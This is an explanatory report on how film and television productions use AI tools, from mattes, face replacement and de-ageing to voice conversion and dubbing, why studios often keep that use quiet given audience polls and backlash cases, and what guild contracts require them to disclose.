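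A video generator can turn one storyboard picture into a moving preview a few seconds long, which helps a director judge the pace of a scene. Traditional previews use 3D models built to scale, so the crew can also use them to check whether a crane will fit in the room. A generated clip has no reliable measurements, so a crew that needs them still has to build the scene in 3D.

### Requests that nobody has approved

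The Animation Guild, the union for Hollywood's animation workers, has described studio staff asking artists to use AI without formal clearance. Such use can be partly secret. The artist and the person making the request know about it, but the legal department, which would have to check the tool's terms and the rights to its output, may not.

A studio can therefore tell reporters in good faith that it has not approved AI on a production while some of its managers are asking for it. In StingRe's account, by contrast, freelancers broke the client's rules on their own initiative, and at The Ankler producer's company, the person in charge chose the tool for script coverage.

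An informal request to use AI can put an artist at risk whether they refuse or agree. The Animation Guild's contract does not stop studios from insisting that artists use AI, and an artist who refuses a manager may not get the next job. Agreeing may break company policy, and if the request was made in conversation and the picture later causes a scandal, the artist may be unable to prove that anyone asked for AI.

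## Which uses stay out of sight during shooting and post-production?

AI work in post-production often ends up on screen, but viewers miss it because effects artists mostly try to make their work look like ordinary footage. It is harder to hide from the production than a chatbot's help with a script, because several people check a finished shot frame by frame. However, they may see a flaw without knowing which software caused it.

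### Cutting out actors

Effects artists spend much of their time making mattes, black-and-white pictures that mark which parts of a frame to keep, so that they can change the background without altering the actor. Without a green screen, somebody has to trace the actor's outline by hand, a job called rotoscoping. Films usually run at 24 frames a second, so a ten-second shot needs 240 tracings.

A machine-learning tool can make the matte instead. Its developers train it on pictures that already have mattes, and the artist corrects its mistakes. The makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, released in March 2022, used software from Runway for this. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, suggests that the film largely escaped criticism partly because it came out before most people had heard of generative AI.

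A more recent example is the television series *Dune: Prophecy*. In *Emmys 2025*, an interview published by the software company Boris FX, the effects house Image Engine described using the company's tools to make mattes and cut characters out of blue screens. It also used machine learning to retime shots, or change their speed. When an editor slows a shot to half speed, even a routine retiming tool has to create 24 frames that the camera never recorded for each second of action, based on the frames on either side.

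### Blue eyes in *Dune: Part Two*

CopyCat, a tool in the effects program Nuke, trains a small neural network on an artist's own work. The artist finishes a few frames by hand and gives the tool the "before" and "after" versions. The program repeatedly measures the network's error in turning each "before" into its "after" and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. The artist then runs the network on the remaining frames. The network can do only one job, but it needs few examples, and they can all come from the production itself.

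The best-documented case is *Dune: Part Two* (2024), in which the Fremen, a desert people, have entirely blue eyes. *Wylie Co. details the making of the blue eyes of the Fremen* (2024), published on the visual effects trade site befores & afters, reproduced the effects house's 21 steps for colouring an eye. An artist removes the film grain, traces the white, iris and pupil separately, and takes out the reflections. After adding the blue, the artist puts back the reflections, eyelashes, veins and grain.

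For the first *Dune* film, the effects supervisor Paul Lambert had artists trace the eyes in 260 shots, according to *Custom Machine Learning Solves the Impossible for Dune 2*, a case study by Puget Systems, which built his computer. This gave him 30,000 pairs of eyes, which he used to train CopyCat, Foundry's machine-learning tool, for the sequel. When the network failed on a new character's eyes, artists at Wylie Co. traced them by hand and Lambert added them to the training material. Cherbetji, who manages machine-learning products at Foundry, describes the same process in *The untapped potential of ML in VFX* but gives slightly different figures of 280 shots and 30,000 single eyes.

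Foundry reported that 40% of the film's 1,000 or so eye shots needed no manual touch-up, which left about 600 for artists to correct. The tool may have saved more than 40% of the artists' time, because correcting a shot may take much less time than starting from nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that tracing the eyes by hand takes ten hours a shot, or 10,000 hours for the whole film. If each of the 600 shots still needed five hours of correction, the artists would spend 3,000 hours and save 7,000. If each needed nine hours, they would save 4,600.

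Cherbetji writes that CopyCat saved thousands of hours, which would be true in both cases. Foundry has a product to sell, but if it had invented the figure, it would probably have chosen one better than 40%. The saving also depended on the hand tracing from the first film, so a production starting from nothing would save less.

The film-makers did not hide this. Lambert described the machine-learning model in the official production notes, which befores & afters (2024) quoted, and Warner Bros. helped Foundry submit the work for an effects award. But Foundry has described the tool in different ways. Cherbetji calls it "non-generative" machine learning and contrasts it with software that raises ethical and copyright concerns, while Foundry advertises the same blue eyes on its product page as an example of AI.

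Lambert's team also used CopyCat to remove an actor's tattoos, which showed through his make-up in infrared footage. On the Italian period drama *Naples to New York*, the effects supervisor Victor Perez used it to replace the floor drains in one sequence, a job that would have taken three artists about a month by hand. Viewers would have no reason to suspect the change, and Perez would have had little reason to disclose it if Foundry had not wanted an example of CopyCat's use.

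### Replacing faces

Face replacement needs a more elaborate network. In one common design, the first half of the network reduces any face to a description of its expression, angle and lighting. The second half, which has a separate version for each person, turns that description back into a picture. To swap a face, the artist feeds in a picture of the double but uses the actor's version of the second half, which produces the actor's face with the double's expression.

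The two stars of *Étoile*, a 2025 Amazon series about elite ballet dancers, were not professional dancers. A vendor called Afterparty VFX put their faces on dance doubles in around 100 shots, totalling more than 20 minutes, according to befores & afters' *Need to do a face swap?* (2025). The production had first tested computer graphics, conventional 2D replacement and Afterparty's mix of AI and other techniques, and found Afterparty's version the most convincing.

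Spinning dancers caused trouble while Afterparty was preparing its test, because its face-swapping software assumed that heads faced the camera. When a dancer turned away, her head shrank, and it grew again when she turned back. Afterparty solved this by fitting a 3D model of the head to the footage and using its position to line up the training pictures.

During the shoot, the actor followed the dancer through each scene at about half speed, in character and in the same lighting, while several cameras filmed. This gave Afterparty pictures of the actor from many of the angles it would need.

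David Gaddie, who supervised the work, also found that a seemingly worse network could give better results. Networks that were good at generating expressions between those in their training material also picked up the dancer's performance, while a network that did this badly could only reproduce what the actor had done. One of the dancers had a wide smile that showed her gums, while the actress Lou de Laâge shows few teeth when she smiles, so the team kept removing open-mouthed pictures from the training material. Afterwards, compositors, the artists who combine the parts of a shot, matched hairlines and skull shapes and repaired frames in which the network had put an eye where the nose should be.

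Productions used doubles long before AI, and usually hid their faces with wide shots and quick cuts. Face replacement allows long takes in which the star seems to do the dancing or stunts, so viewers lose the clue that those shots and cuts gave them. The technical paper *Deep Learned Face Swapping in Feature Film Production* is about its use for stunts.

Large films used related techniques before *Étoile*. Follows lists two from 2024. In *Furiosa*, the effects house Rising Sun Pictures blended Anya Taylor-Joy with a younger performer in about 150 shots. In *Kingdom of the Planet of the Apes*, Wētā FX used a facial deep-learning system in more than 1,500 shots.

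Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), Disney's effects house, seems to have made face replacement a regular line of business. ILM's *FaceSwap Supervisor* (2026), a job advert from July 2026, mentions a global FaceSwap group. The supervisor would direct artists and help to price face replacement for future projects. Applicants needed experience with neural networks and with software such as CopyCat or DeepFaceLab, a program for making deepfakes. Two months later, ILM's *FaceSwap Artist* (2026) sought people at all levels of experience. Neither advert names a film, but ILM would be unlikely to organise a group and price its work without expecting customers.

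Another ILM advert, *CG Supervisor* (2026), is weaker evidence than it first appears, because ILM stated that the role was not open. It was only collecting CVs in case it needed a supervisor in Vancouver later. Part of one of the advert's eleven duties is to "explore emerging technologies (including AI/Machine Learning)". The Los Angeles Times, as quoted by Slashdot, used the same words when it reported that ILM was searching for supervisors. The newspaper may have found the phrase in other adverts too, but if it counted this one, at least one of its 30 or so AI jobs was not a real vacancy.

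### What "AI de-ageing" can mean

People use the phrase "AI de-ageing" for films made in very different ways. For *The Irishman* (2019), ILM placed infrared cameras beside the main camera to record the actors' faces. Its software turned the recordings into moving 3D models and transferred the movement to younger versions of the faces, according to Pedersen in *RenderMan at ILM*. The film has 500 shots with fully digital heads. An AI program called Facefinder sorted through the actors' past performances for reference, and ILM's *The Irishman* adds that machine learning helped artists find flaws in the finished images. Neither tool generated the faces in the film.

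The young Will Smith in *Gemini Man* (2019) was also a digital model. Artists at Wētā FX scanned the actor in detail and built an exact copy of him at 51, then made the 23-year-old version. They even photographed the backs of his teeth, according to fxguide's *Face it Will*. Guy Williams, Wētā's effects supervisor on the film, called the job "a complete creature replacement".

*Here* (2024), which follows a family in one room over many decades, used a neural network to make its actors' faces younger. The effects company Metaphysic collected pictures of Tom Hanks from his old films, sorted them by age, expression and lighting, and trained networks to produce his face at 18, 30 or 45. befores & afters' *‘Here’* (2024) reports a total of 53 "character minutes" of full-face replacement for the four main actors.

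Metaphysic also ran a version of the networks during filming, at a lower resolution than the one for the final film so that it could keep up with the camera. One monitor showed the actors as they were, and another showed their younger faces about six frames, or a quarter of a second, later. Hanks checked the second monitor between takes to see whether he was moving like a young man.

Artists then had a lot to correct. The networks sometimes produced a face more like Hanks's brother than Hanks, and they treated an older actor's drooping eyelids as a squint. When two characters kissed, artists had to paint out the person in front, replace the face behind, then put the first person back. In some head turns, too little of the face was visible for the network to use, so the team tracked a rough 3D head onto the actor and projected the last good frame onto it.

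Jo Plaete, who led the work at Metaphysic, said the high-resolution network took about a second to produce a frame, compared with 25 hours for traditional rendering. That makes the computing about 90,000 times faster. But Kevin Baillie, the film's effects supervisor, estimated that the process as a whole reached a nearly finished face only about ten times faster than traditional methods. The two comparisons measure slightly different things, but the time people spend on the work would account for much of the difference.

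So the phrase can mislead in both directions. Applying it to *The Irishman* or *Gemini Man* credits AI with work that artists did with 3D models. But someone who knows this might wrongly reject the phrase for *Here*, where networks did generate the faces. Even there, the phrase leaves out the artists who chose the training pictures and corrected the results. Metaphysic encouraged this misunderstanding by advertising that its live system produced finished face swaps "without the need for further compositing or VFX work". On *Here*, the live version was a preview, and the final faces needed plenty of compositing and VFX work.

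### Generated backgrounds, crowds, smoke and fire

Effects artists traditionally make smoke and fire by simulating how gas moves, or by filming the real thing against black and laying it over a shot. They can also use a generative model, which typically starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to the prompt. A video model does this for many frames together so that the smoke drifts consistently between them. A compositor then matches the result to the colour, focus and grain of the original footage.

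Smoke suits this method because it has no fixed shape. Viewers would notice a generated hand with six fingers, but they don't know what a particular puff of smoke should look like. A distant crowd is also fairly easy to generate, while a nearby one needs faces and hands that stay consistent as people move. The generated river in Jon Erwin's *Young Washington* shows that these elements can also be large, though Erwin has talked about it openly.

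One effects artist, speaking anonymously, has described using generative AI to make small elements in their own work and thinks most viewers will not notice. That prediction is plausible for something like background smoke, but it is only the artist's opinion. The artist doesn't name a film, so nobody can check the account or tell whether the client knew, and a single account isn't enough to show how common the practice is.

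*Here* also used AI for a background. The view through the living-room window came from a game engine, and Baillie wanted more detail than it provided. According to fxguide's *fxpodcast #379*, artists ran the pictures through Magnific, an AI program that enlarges an image and invents fine detail according to a prompt. Part of the view was therefore AI-generated, though people in the trade call this process upscaling, which makes it sound like sharpening a photograph.

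ILM's *Industrial Light & Magic, Advanced Development Group Intern, Summer 2026*, as posted on a job board, describes an internship that included creating generative networks for skies with a wide range of brightness, which artists can use to light a digital scene. The group works on *Star Wars* stories with real-time technology, so the skies might not be for a film.

The use of AI to create crowds has been discussed more than documented. Hannan reported that Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who acted in *Marty Supreme*, argued in October 2025 that AI extras could save millions of dollars. He was promoting the idea, and his remarks do not show that the film used AI extras.

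A dispute over *Stop! That! Train!* in 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify AI-generated shots. An early reviewer on the film site Letterboxd thought some shots looked like AI and pointed out that a company called Acme AI was credited for visual effects. The director, Adam Shankman, replied that there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI" and that human hands had made every shot. Hannan calls the statement carefully worded. It could be true even if an artist used AI to carry out a person's idea, but it could equally mean that the film used no AI. An AI company can also do conventional effects work, so the credit does not prove that the film used AI.

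### Repairing and changing voices

If traffic noise spoils a line of dialogue, the actor may have to return months later and say it again in a studio. Source separation can sometimes avoid this. Engineers mix clean speech with noise and train a network to recover the speech. The trained network can then extract dialogue from recordings that have no clean version. Separation mostly removes unwanted sound, but the network may also have to estimate sounds that the noise covered.

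Voice conversion software keeps the words, timing and melody of a recording but rebuilds the speech in a different voice. For the Hungarian dialogue in *The Brutalist*, Respeecher's software transferred pronunciation from recordings of the film's editor to the actors' voices. Hannan writes that the makers of *Emilia Pérez* used Respeecher's technology to extend a lead actress's vocal range. On *Here*, Respeecher worked with Skywalker Sound to make the actors' voices younger, fxguide reported.

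All of these films came out in 2024. Skywalker Sound's recruitment gives a clearer picture than any film of what it has been trying to build since then. Lucasfilm's *Sr Staff R&D Engineer* (2026), an advert from August, describes a job leading work on voice transfer, source separation and generative audio for a "next-generation soundtrack platform". The engineer would also help Skywalker Sound adapt models to individual users and carry them over from one project to the next. The platform is planned as an online service, so Skywalker Sound seems to want a lasting product rather than a tool for one film.

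But the platform may be far from finished. Lucasfilm advertised the same job a year earlier in *Sr Staff R&D Engineer* (2025) and again in April 2026. The company may have struggled to fill the position or wanted several people. Either way, the three adverts don't represent three new AI projects.

### Dubbing with altered lips

Viewers can usually tell that a film is dubbed because the actors' lips don't match the words, but AI can remove that clue. After a translator writes new dialogue, a voice actor or synthetic voice speaks it. A neural network then redraws the area around the actor's mouth in every frame to match the new sounds, and a compositor blends the new mouth into the face. If this goes well, someone who sees only the English dub might think the actor spoke English on set.

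The evidence that Hollywood studios use AI to alter actors' lips for dubbing is weak. The Los Angeles Times, as quoted by Slashdot, concluded from job adverts that Disney, Netflix and Amazon were building repeatable AI methods for dubbing. Those methods could include altering lips, but they could also be limited to translation or synthetic voices, which leave the picture unchanged.

The animation company Toonstar uses AI for lip-syncing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025). A cartoon character has no original performance to alter, so this is closer to ordinary animation. John Attanasio, a Toonstar founder, said that AI would make animation "80 percent faster and 90 percent cheaper". He was describing the whole process and promoting his own company, so his figures are weak evidence about dubbing.

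### Reframing films for phones

Widescreen television has a 16:9 picture, while a phone held upright is roughly 9:16. An upright crop that keeps the full height of a widescreen frame therefore keeps only about 32% of its width, so someone has to choose which part to show. AI software can find the faces, identify who is speaking and move the crop smoothly to follow them. Two people at opposite ends of a table won't both fit, so the software has to cut between them or generate extra picture above and below the original frame.

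Social Department, a start-up in Los Angeles, uses AI to cut old series into scenes for social media. Its founder, Jonathan Verk, told The Economist that AI is particularly useful for turning horizontal video into vertical. Most viewers will realise that an old television scene has been cropped to fit their phone, but they are less likely to know that software chose the crop.

### What vendors advertise and what they tell the trade

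Vendors advertise tools for making mattes, retiming shots, retouching faces and copying an artist's corrections, and Social Department promotes its reframing. The fullest accounts of the face replacement in *Étoile*, and of the younger voices and generated window views in *Here*, come from trade articles and podcasts. Baillie also discussed the film's upscaling and transitions in *The wide use of machine learning VFX techniques on ‘Here’* (befores & afters, 2025), and Baillie and Plaete presented its de-ageing at a computer graphics conference in *Time-Traveling VFX* (2025). Anyone can find this material, but its main audience is other effects professionals. The evidence for small generated elements that artists add to shots without publicity is anonymous.

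The difference is better explained by who benefits from talking about the AI than by how much of it is on screen. *Étoile* has more than 20 minutes of replaced faces, while a small generated element might be visible for a second or two. Foundry and Boris FX want to sell software, and Afterparty can win work by showing other supervisors that it solved a difficult problem. An artist who generates some smoke gains little by announcing it, and could lose money if clients then expect smoke to cost less.

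A tool is also easier to talk about if it did not learn from other people's art, as Follows pointed out. CopyCat learned from hand-finished shots of the first *Dune* film, and the actors in *Here* took part in making their younger faces. Artists who use a general-purpose image generator usually can't say whose pictures it learned from. But the makers of *Here* talked about Magnific, another general-purpose tool, so people sometimes discuss a tool despite doubts about its training data. They may have felt safer because they were talking to people who do the same work.

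## How much of the silence comes from fear of audiences?

The effects supervisors who explain their AI work to trade magazines are talking to colleagues. Hollywood tells the public much less, and the usual explanation is that viewers would object. That explanation relies on several steps:

1. Many viewers dislike the use of AI in films.
2. They punish films that they know used it, by staying away or by attacking the people responsible.
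3. They cannot detect most uses for themselves.
4. A production that keeps quiet will therefore usually lose less than one that announces its use of AI.

This reasoning may hold only for some productions, because viewers mind some uses of AI much more than others and notice some more easily.

### Which uses people object to

In October 2026, Variety published a feature on Hollywood's growing acceptance of AI. A Russian summary of it, Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, reports that a wide gap remains between the industry's willingness to use AI and viewers' desire to watch the results.

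The size of the gap depends on what the AI does. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 adult American citizens between 2 and 5 October 2025 whether it was acceptable for film-makers to use AI in various ways.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Creating dubbed soundtracks | 52% | 27% | 20% |
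| Voicing dialogue in a language foreign to the actors | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| Cutting the film together | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Generating a narrator's voice | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Composing the score | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Making trailers | 36% | 39% | 25% |

The poll has a margin of error of four percentage points, so opinion on using AI for narration, making actors look younger and trailers was roughly evenly split. Music was the only use in the table that noticeably more people rejected than accepted. Nearly three times as many people accepted AI visual effects as rejected them.

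The entertainment data company Luminate reported in *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) that Americans were more likely to feel uncomfortable than comfortable with AI in most film and television processes, and that AI actors and screenplays made them most uncomfortable. In a study with TheWrap, the National Research Group, which surveys audiences for studios, found that 56% of people thought AI actors would never be as good as human actors, while 7% thought they already were. The question was about quality, though, and someone who thinks AI actors are inferior could still watch a film with one in a small part.

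YouGov found more acceptance than rejection for six of the nine uses in the table, while Luminate found more discomfort than comfort with most uses. Both findings can be true, because YouGov asked what was acceptable and Luminate asked how people felt, and a viewer can feel uneasy about something without wanting film-makers to stop. YouGov also asked about subtitles, which hardly affect the film itself. Viewers may also have become less accepting in the six months between the two reports.

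There is least evidence that Hollywood uses AI in the ways people object to most. None of the studios' job adverts were for producing AI scripts or AI actors, and Netflix says it uses generative AI mostly in post-production. So a studio that hides AI effects because it thinks the public hates them may be misjudging the public.

A studio could still have good reason to worry about the 21% who told YouGov that AI effects are unacceptable. Suppose a quarter of them refused to see a film because it used AI. The film would lose about 5% of its audience, or $5m of a $100m gross, which could easily be more than the AI saved on a handful of shots. But YouGov did not ask whether people would stay away, and people often keep buying things they tell pollsters they disapprove of.

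Young viewers may be a particular worry. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) reported in November that NRG's data showed broad opposition to AI in entertainment, although young people have adopted AI themselves. The article began a series on Generation Z, which TheWrap calls entertainment's fastest-growing audience.

### What an AI label does to the same work

People answer polls about AI in the abstract, but a film has other qualities that might matter more to them. The director Steven Soderbergh put about ten minutes of AI-generated material into a documentary about John Lennon, and he thinks it improved the film. According to Фильм Про, he argued that people would probably have discussed the same material very differently if he had spent two years and $2.5m making it with traditional effects.

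In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) showed people the same art under different labels. People valued a work less when the label attributed it to AI, even if they could not distinguish it from human work, and even if they believed a person had collaborated with the AI. The collaboration result matters for film, where people nearly always choose and correct the AI's output.

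*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that use AI, involving, among others, professors, managers, creative workers and investment funds. Those who disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not. Clients' trust in a graphic designer, for instance, fell by about 20%. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

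These experiments support the claim that disclosure has a downside, but they are a poor guide to ticket sales. A client has to trust a designer to do the job, while someone buying a ticket to a thriller mostly needs to expect a good evening. The experiments also make the label unusually prominent by keeping everything else the same. People choosing a film think about the stars, the trailer, the reviews and what their friends want to see, and might barely notice a line about AI.

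A streaming service could run a more useful test by adding a notice about AI to a film's page for a random half of its subscribers, then comparing how many people in each half started the film and how many finished it. The first comparison would show whether the notice put people off, and the second whether it spoiled the film for those who watched anyway.

### The end of *Punky Duck*

The harshest punishment in any recent case was the cancellation of *Punky Duck*, an animated series that nobody had seen. Amazon announced the series on 27 May 2026, according to Tangermann in *Amazon’s AI-Generated Animated Series Canceled After Relentless Derision*. It was one of three series from the GenAI Creators' Fund, through which Amazon MGM and Amazon's cloud computing business offer film-makers money and AI tools.

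The director, Jorge Gutiérrez, was an unlikely person to lead an AI project, because he had criticised generative AI on social media in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (TheWrap, *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*). He later told Variety that he had accepted the project because AI was already entering animation studios and he wanted to guarantee artists "a seat at the table" (interview retold in GeekTyrant, *Animator Jorge Gutiérrez Quickly Killed His Own Amazon Show After Death Threats*).

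People sent death threats to Gutiérrez and his wife and put their home address online. Somebody edited his Wikipedia page to call him a sellout. On Thursday he said he was listening to everybody, and on Friday morning he withdrew. In his statement that day he apologised to the people he had upset and did not mention the threats. In the later interview he said he had been "taking my family to hell".

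The reaction came from people in the industry as well as from audiences. Lang wrote in *No Punky Duck* that many critics saw the partnership as an endorsement of tools that threaten animation jobs and exploit artists' protected work. Lang thought the reaction was especially intense because Gutiérrez was known for putting artists first. According to GeekTyrant, many of his peers felt that he had changed sides. A studio that fears a similar reaction is therefore partly afraid of people it may want to hire.

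The consequences for Amazon were fairly small. It lost one of the three series and, by Gutiérrez's account, told him to do whatever was best for his family. It did not give up on AI. In October, Barmack (2026) reported in *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back* that Prime Video was streaming *Castle Walls*, a two-part Turkish melodrama in which AI did much of the visual work. Amazon had also bought an AI-generated film based on a Turkish crime series. If Amazon became quieter about AI after *Punky Duck*, it did so for less than five months.

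Gutiérrez told Variety that AI was "a black-and-white issue", with no position between for and against. He predicted that artists would stay out of studios' decisions about AI because those who get involved are "crucified", and that studios would make bad decisions without them. A director who agrees with him could refuse to work with AI, or could use it without saying so.

### The reaction to A24's deal with Google

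The criticism of A24 in June 2026 began when The Wall Street Journal reported the studio's $75m partnership with Google DeepMind, and it did not concern a particular film. Kotaku found many fans saying they would cancel their subscriptions to AAA24, the studio's membership scheme. Salon (2026) told film lovers that no studio was their ally.

The deal itself was not obviously alarming. Salon described it as covering workflows such as storyboarding, which viewers never see. The film columnist Teddy Kim, who was surprised by the backlash, said Google would get none of A24's library or data. By comparison, Faber noted that the studio Lionsgate has partnered with the AI company Runway to make videos with models trained on Lionsgate's own output.

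A24's reputation explains the reaction to its agreement better than the agreement's terms do. Its fans associate it with unusual, personal films. It had also just had a hit with *Backrooms*, which some viewers interpreted as a criticism of AI and whose director openly opposes the technology. Faber reported that some fans accused the studio of hypocrisy. A company with a less devoted following might have drawn very little criticism for signing the same agreement.

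A24 kept its AI partnership. Its spokesperson, Sophia Shin, said the studio wanted "an active hand in shaping new tools", according to TheWrap's *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash*. A24 has not published figures for AAA24 cancellations, and some people who announced on social media that they were cancelling may not have done so. The episode therefore shows that disclosing an AI partnership can anger loyal customers, but not that the studio lost much money.

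### How viewers caught *Ice Cream Man*

The third step of the argument, that viewers cannot detect most AI, failed for Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man*. Before its release in August 2026, people at early screenings noticed what looked like AI in an illustrated flashback about the villain's past and in cartoons that the characters watch, according to Cartoon Brew's *Eli Roth Confirms ‘Ice Cream Man’ GenAI Use*. The cartoons are in the style of the Fleischer studio, which made the early Betty Boop films. The A.V. Club traced the dispute to a reviewer on a Reddit horror forum who complained of excessive AI.

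Eli Roth at first said that people had made the animated sequences in *Ice Cream Man* using traditional methods. On 5 August, Welch (2026) reported in *Eli Roth Confirms 'Ice Cream Man' Contains Generative AI* that Roth had since confirmed the film contained generative AI. "I misspoke," Roth said. He told Polygon that the film used AI in "a very small portion of a few scenes".

Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, told Cheng that he recognised the AI in the cinema. He found the animation repetitive yet different every time, as if it were trying to imitate a style. His account is believable, but the film opened after the argument had begun, so he may have heard about it beforehand. The audiences at early screenings provide better evidence, although they also had a clue in the credits, which list Dark Half, a company that specialises in AI visual effects.

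The cartoons were easier to recognize as AI than most AI footage, such as background smoke, because they filled the screen and imitated a well-known style, so viewers could compare them with real examples. Viewers have presumably not noticed most of the AI use in Netflix's 300 or so titles, though much of it may never have reached the screen.

Famous cases cannot show how often viewers detect AI, because nobody hears about the uses that viewers miss. Viewers also accuse films wrongly, or at least without proof, as in the dispute over a taxi in the *Spider-Man* art book. That weakens the case for silence a little, because a production that says nothing can still be accused. A production that used no AI may also struggle to convince people that it didn't.

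### Announcing AI use or being found out

Being found out could do more harm than disclosing AI use, because people may feel deceived as well as annoyed. Schilke and Reimann found in their final experiment that disclosure reduced trust, but exposure by somebody else reduced it more.

A production can still lose less money by keeping quiet if exposure is unlikely. Suppose that announcing AI use would cost a film $1m in lost sales, while being found out would cost it $3m. Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of being found out is below one in three. For a little AI-generated smoke, that chance might be one in a hundred, so the expected loss from silence would be only $30,000. For several minutes of AI-generated cartoons, the chance might be well over a half, so announcing them would be cheaper.

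The real cases do not show a consistent difference. *Punky Duck* ended within two days of its announcement. *The Brutalist* became controversial during its awards campaign, after its editor talked about the software that altered the actors' Hungarian, but it received ten nominations at the 2025 Oscars and won three, including Best Actor, according to Hannan. Adrien Brody's winning performance included some of the altered speech.

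Oscar voters work in the film business, so their votes are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The use of AI was also mild, correcting only the pronunciation of lines the actors had spoken. In YouGov's poll, more people accepted than rejected a bigger intervention, generating dialogue in a language the actors do not speak. Still, the host, Conan O'Brien, joked at the ceremony that "we did not use AI to make this show", which LAist took as a reference to *The Brutalist* and two other nominated films. Hannan expects the controversy to remain part of *The Brutalist*'s legacy.

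Timing probably explains much of the contrast with *Punky Duck*. When a series has only been announced, its director can still leave, and critics have nothing to judge but the use of AI. A finished film has performances, reviews and admirers, and its makers cannot withdraw from it. So film-makers might do best to disclose AI use when the film is ready to be seen rather than when they sign the contract.

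Roth's case also shows the risk of making false statements. He might have avoided criticism if he had said nothing about how his team made the cartoons. After he described a traditional process, the story became about whether he had told the truth, even though he admitted to only a small amount of AI.

### Whether disclosure has cost a film money

*Ice Cream Man* comes closest to showing that knowledge of AI use can hurt ticket sales. Its use of AI was confirmed on 5 August, two days before it opened. 1428 Elm's *Eli Roth's Ice Cream Man flops at the box office* (2026) reported a very poor return after the first weekend, but blamed bad marketing and terrible reviews. Dark Horizons' *"Ice Cream Man" AI Use Sparks Controversy* put the film's cost at $5.5m and its Rotten Tomatoes score at 33%. Horror films with reviews like that often fail even when AI isn't an issue. Comparing advance bookings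 before and after 5 August would be more informative than the weekend total, though reviews appearing in the same few days could also have affected bookings.

An earlier horror film, *Late Night With the Devil* (2024), had the opposite result. Its directors used AI to help make three still images that appear in the film. The Ankler recalled the online criticism of even this minimal use, and Dazed covered the calls for a boycott. The film then took about $2.8m in its first weekend in American cinemas, the best opening its distributor, IFC Films, had ever had, and its reviews were excellent. Comparing two films proves little, but the quality of their reviews would explain both results without any AI effect.

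None of these cases is good evidence that disclosed AI use has cost a film money. A modest loss could easily go unnoticed, because nobody can predict a film's takings to within 5% or 10%. *Late Night With the Devil* might have taken $3m without the boycott calls. In its April report, Luminate described discomfort with AI as "potentially damaging" to people's interest in watching, which is a reasonable guess about their behaviour rather than a measurement of it.

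Losses would be even harder to see on streaming services. A subscriber who objects to AI in one Netflix series can watch another for the same fee, so Netflix loses money only if people cancel. A cinema film loses a ticket sale each time someone decides not to see it. If companies fear audiences because they could lose money, that fear should be stronger at companies that depend on ticket sales.

### Who has most to fear

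Individual film-makers have more to fear than studios do. With *Punky Duck*, Amazon lost one series, but Gutiérrez and his family received death threats. A year earlier, in April 2025, Natasha Lyonne announced that *Uncanny Valley*, her first film as a director, would use AI from Asteria, the company she had co-founded. Much of the criticism that followed was also personal, though less frightening. One Reddit user accused her of going on strike for protection from AI and then using it against other creative workers, and another said they would assume she didn't know how to direct. Her reply that the model was trained on licensed material did little to calm people down, according to TheWrap's *AI Is Still a Dirty Word in Hollywood. That’s the Problem*.

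The same article has the most direct evidence that such reactions cause silence. An executive at an AI start-up told TheWrap that a few famous actors were already working on projects involving AI but would not talk about it publicly for fear of a backlash. The executive is anonymous, benefits if people think that stars use AI, and was describing other people's motives. Still, the claim is modest, and anyone who had seen what happened to Lyonne would have had good reason to keep quiet.

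Fear of audiences explains much less of the silence among people the public has never heard of, such as freelance illustrators, who depend on clients rather than fans.

Studios fall somewhere in between. Netflix gave investors a total but named very few titles. It may have wanted credit for its savings without starting an argument about each series, but it would probably have done the same if it thought subscribers did not care.

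## What must studios tell the guilds, and does fear of them keep studios silent?

Guild contracts require studios to give certain information to writers, actors, directors or unions, but none of the duties below requires studios to inform the audience.

| What the studio does | Whom it must tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a writer AI-generated material | That writer | The guild's summary gives no deadline |
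| Uses generative AI in development or production, or plans to | The WGA | At meetings at least twice a year, if the guild asks |
| Sells a licence to train a public AI model on writers' scripts | The WGA | In writing, with no deadline |
| Makes or uses a digital replica in a way that needs consent | The performer | Before the use |
| Wants a synthetic performer in a human role | SAG-AFTRA | Before the use, with time to bargain |
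| Sells a licence to train a public AI model on performances | SAG-AFTRA | In writing |
| Plans to use AI on a project | The director | During talks about hiring |
| Wants generative AI for the creative elements of a film | The director | Before the use |

### Writers and their scripts

The duty to tell writers about AI-generated material dates from 2023 and protects their pay and credit. Without it, a studio could generate a poor screenplay, hand it to a writer and pay only for a rewrite. According to the WGA's *Know Your Rights*, the contract treats that writer as the screenplay's first writer. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that this status affects credit, residuals (payments for later showings) and other pay. But writers can't claim these rights if they don't know that AI generated the script.

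Writers, too, must get the company's consent before using AI on a job, and they must follow its policies. A writer who gets permission still counts as the author of the result and loses no credit. A writer who uses a chatbot without asking has broken the rules and so has a reason to hide it from the studio. The contract may therefore lead some writers to conceal their use of AI, even though it makes studios more open with writers.

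The memorandum of agreement between the WGA (2026) and the AMPTP, dated 4 April, contains one new duty to give notice, which concerns the sale of scripts as training data. It adds no requirement to report each use of AI, though readers could get that impression from *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, in which the law firm Jackson Lewis describes the WGA's approach as emphasising transparency and the ability to monitor how companies use AI.

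A studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts covered by the agreement to an outside company, for payment, to train a generative AI system. This duty applies only if the system is "public-facing", commercially available and meant to create new material. If the guild asks, the studio must then discuss the licence, including any payment for writers.

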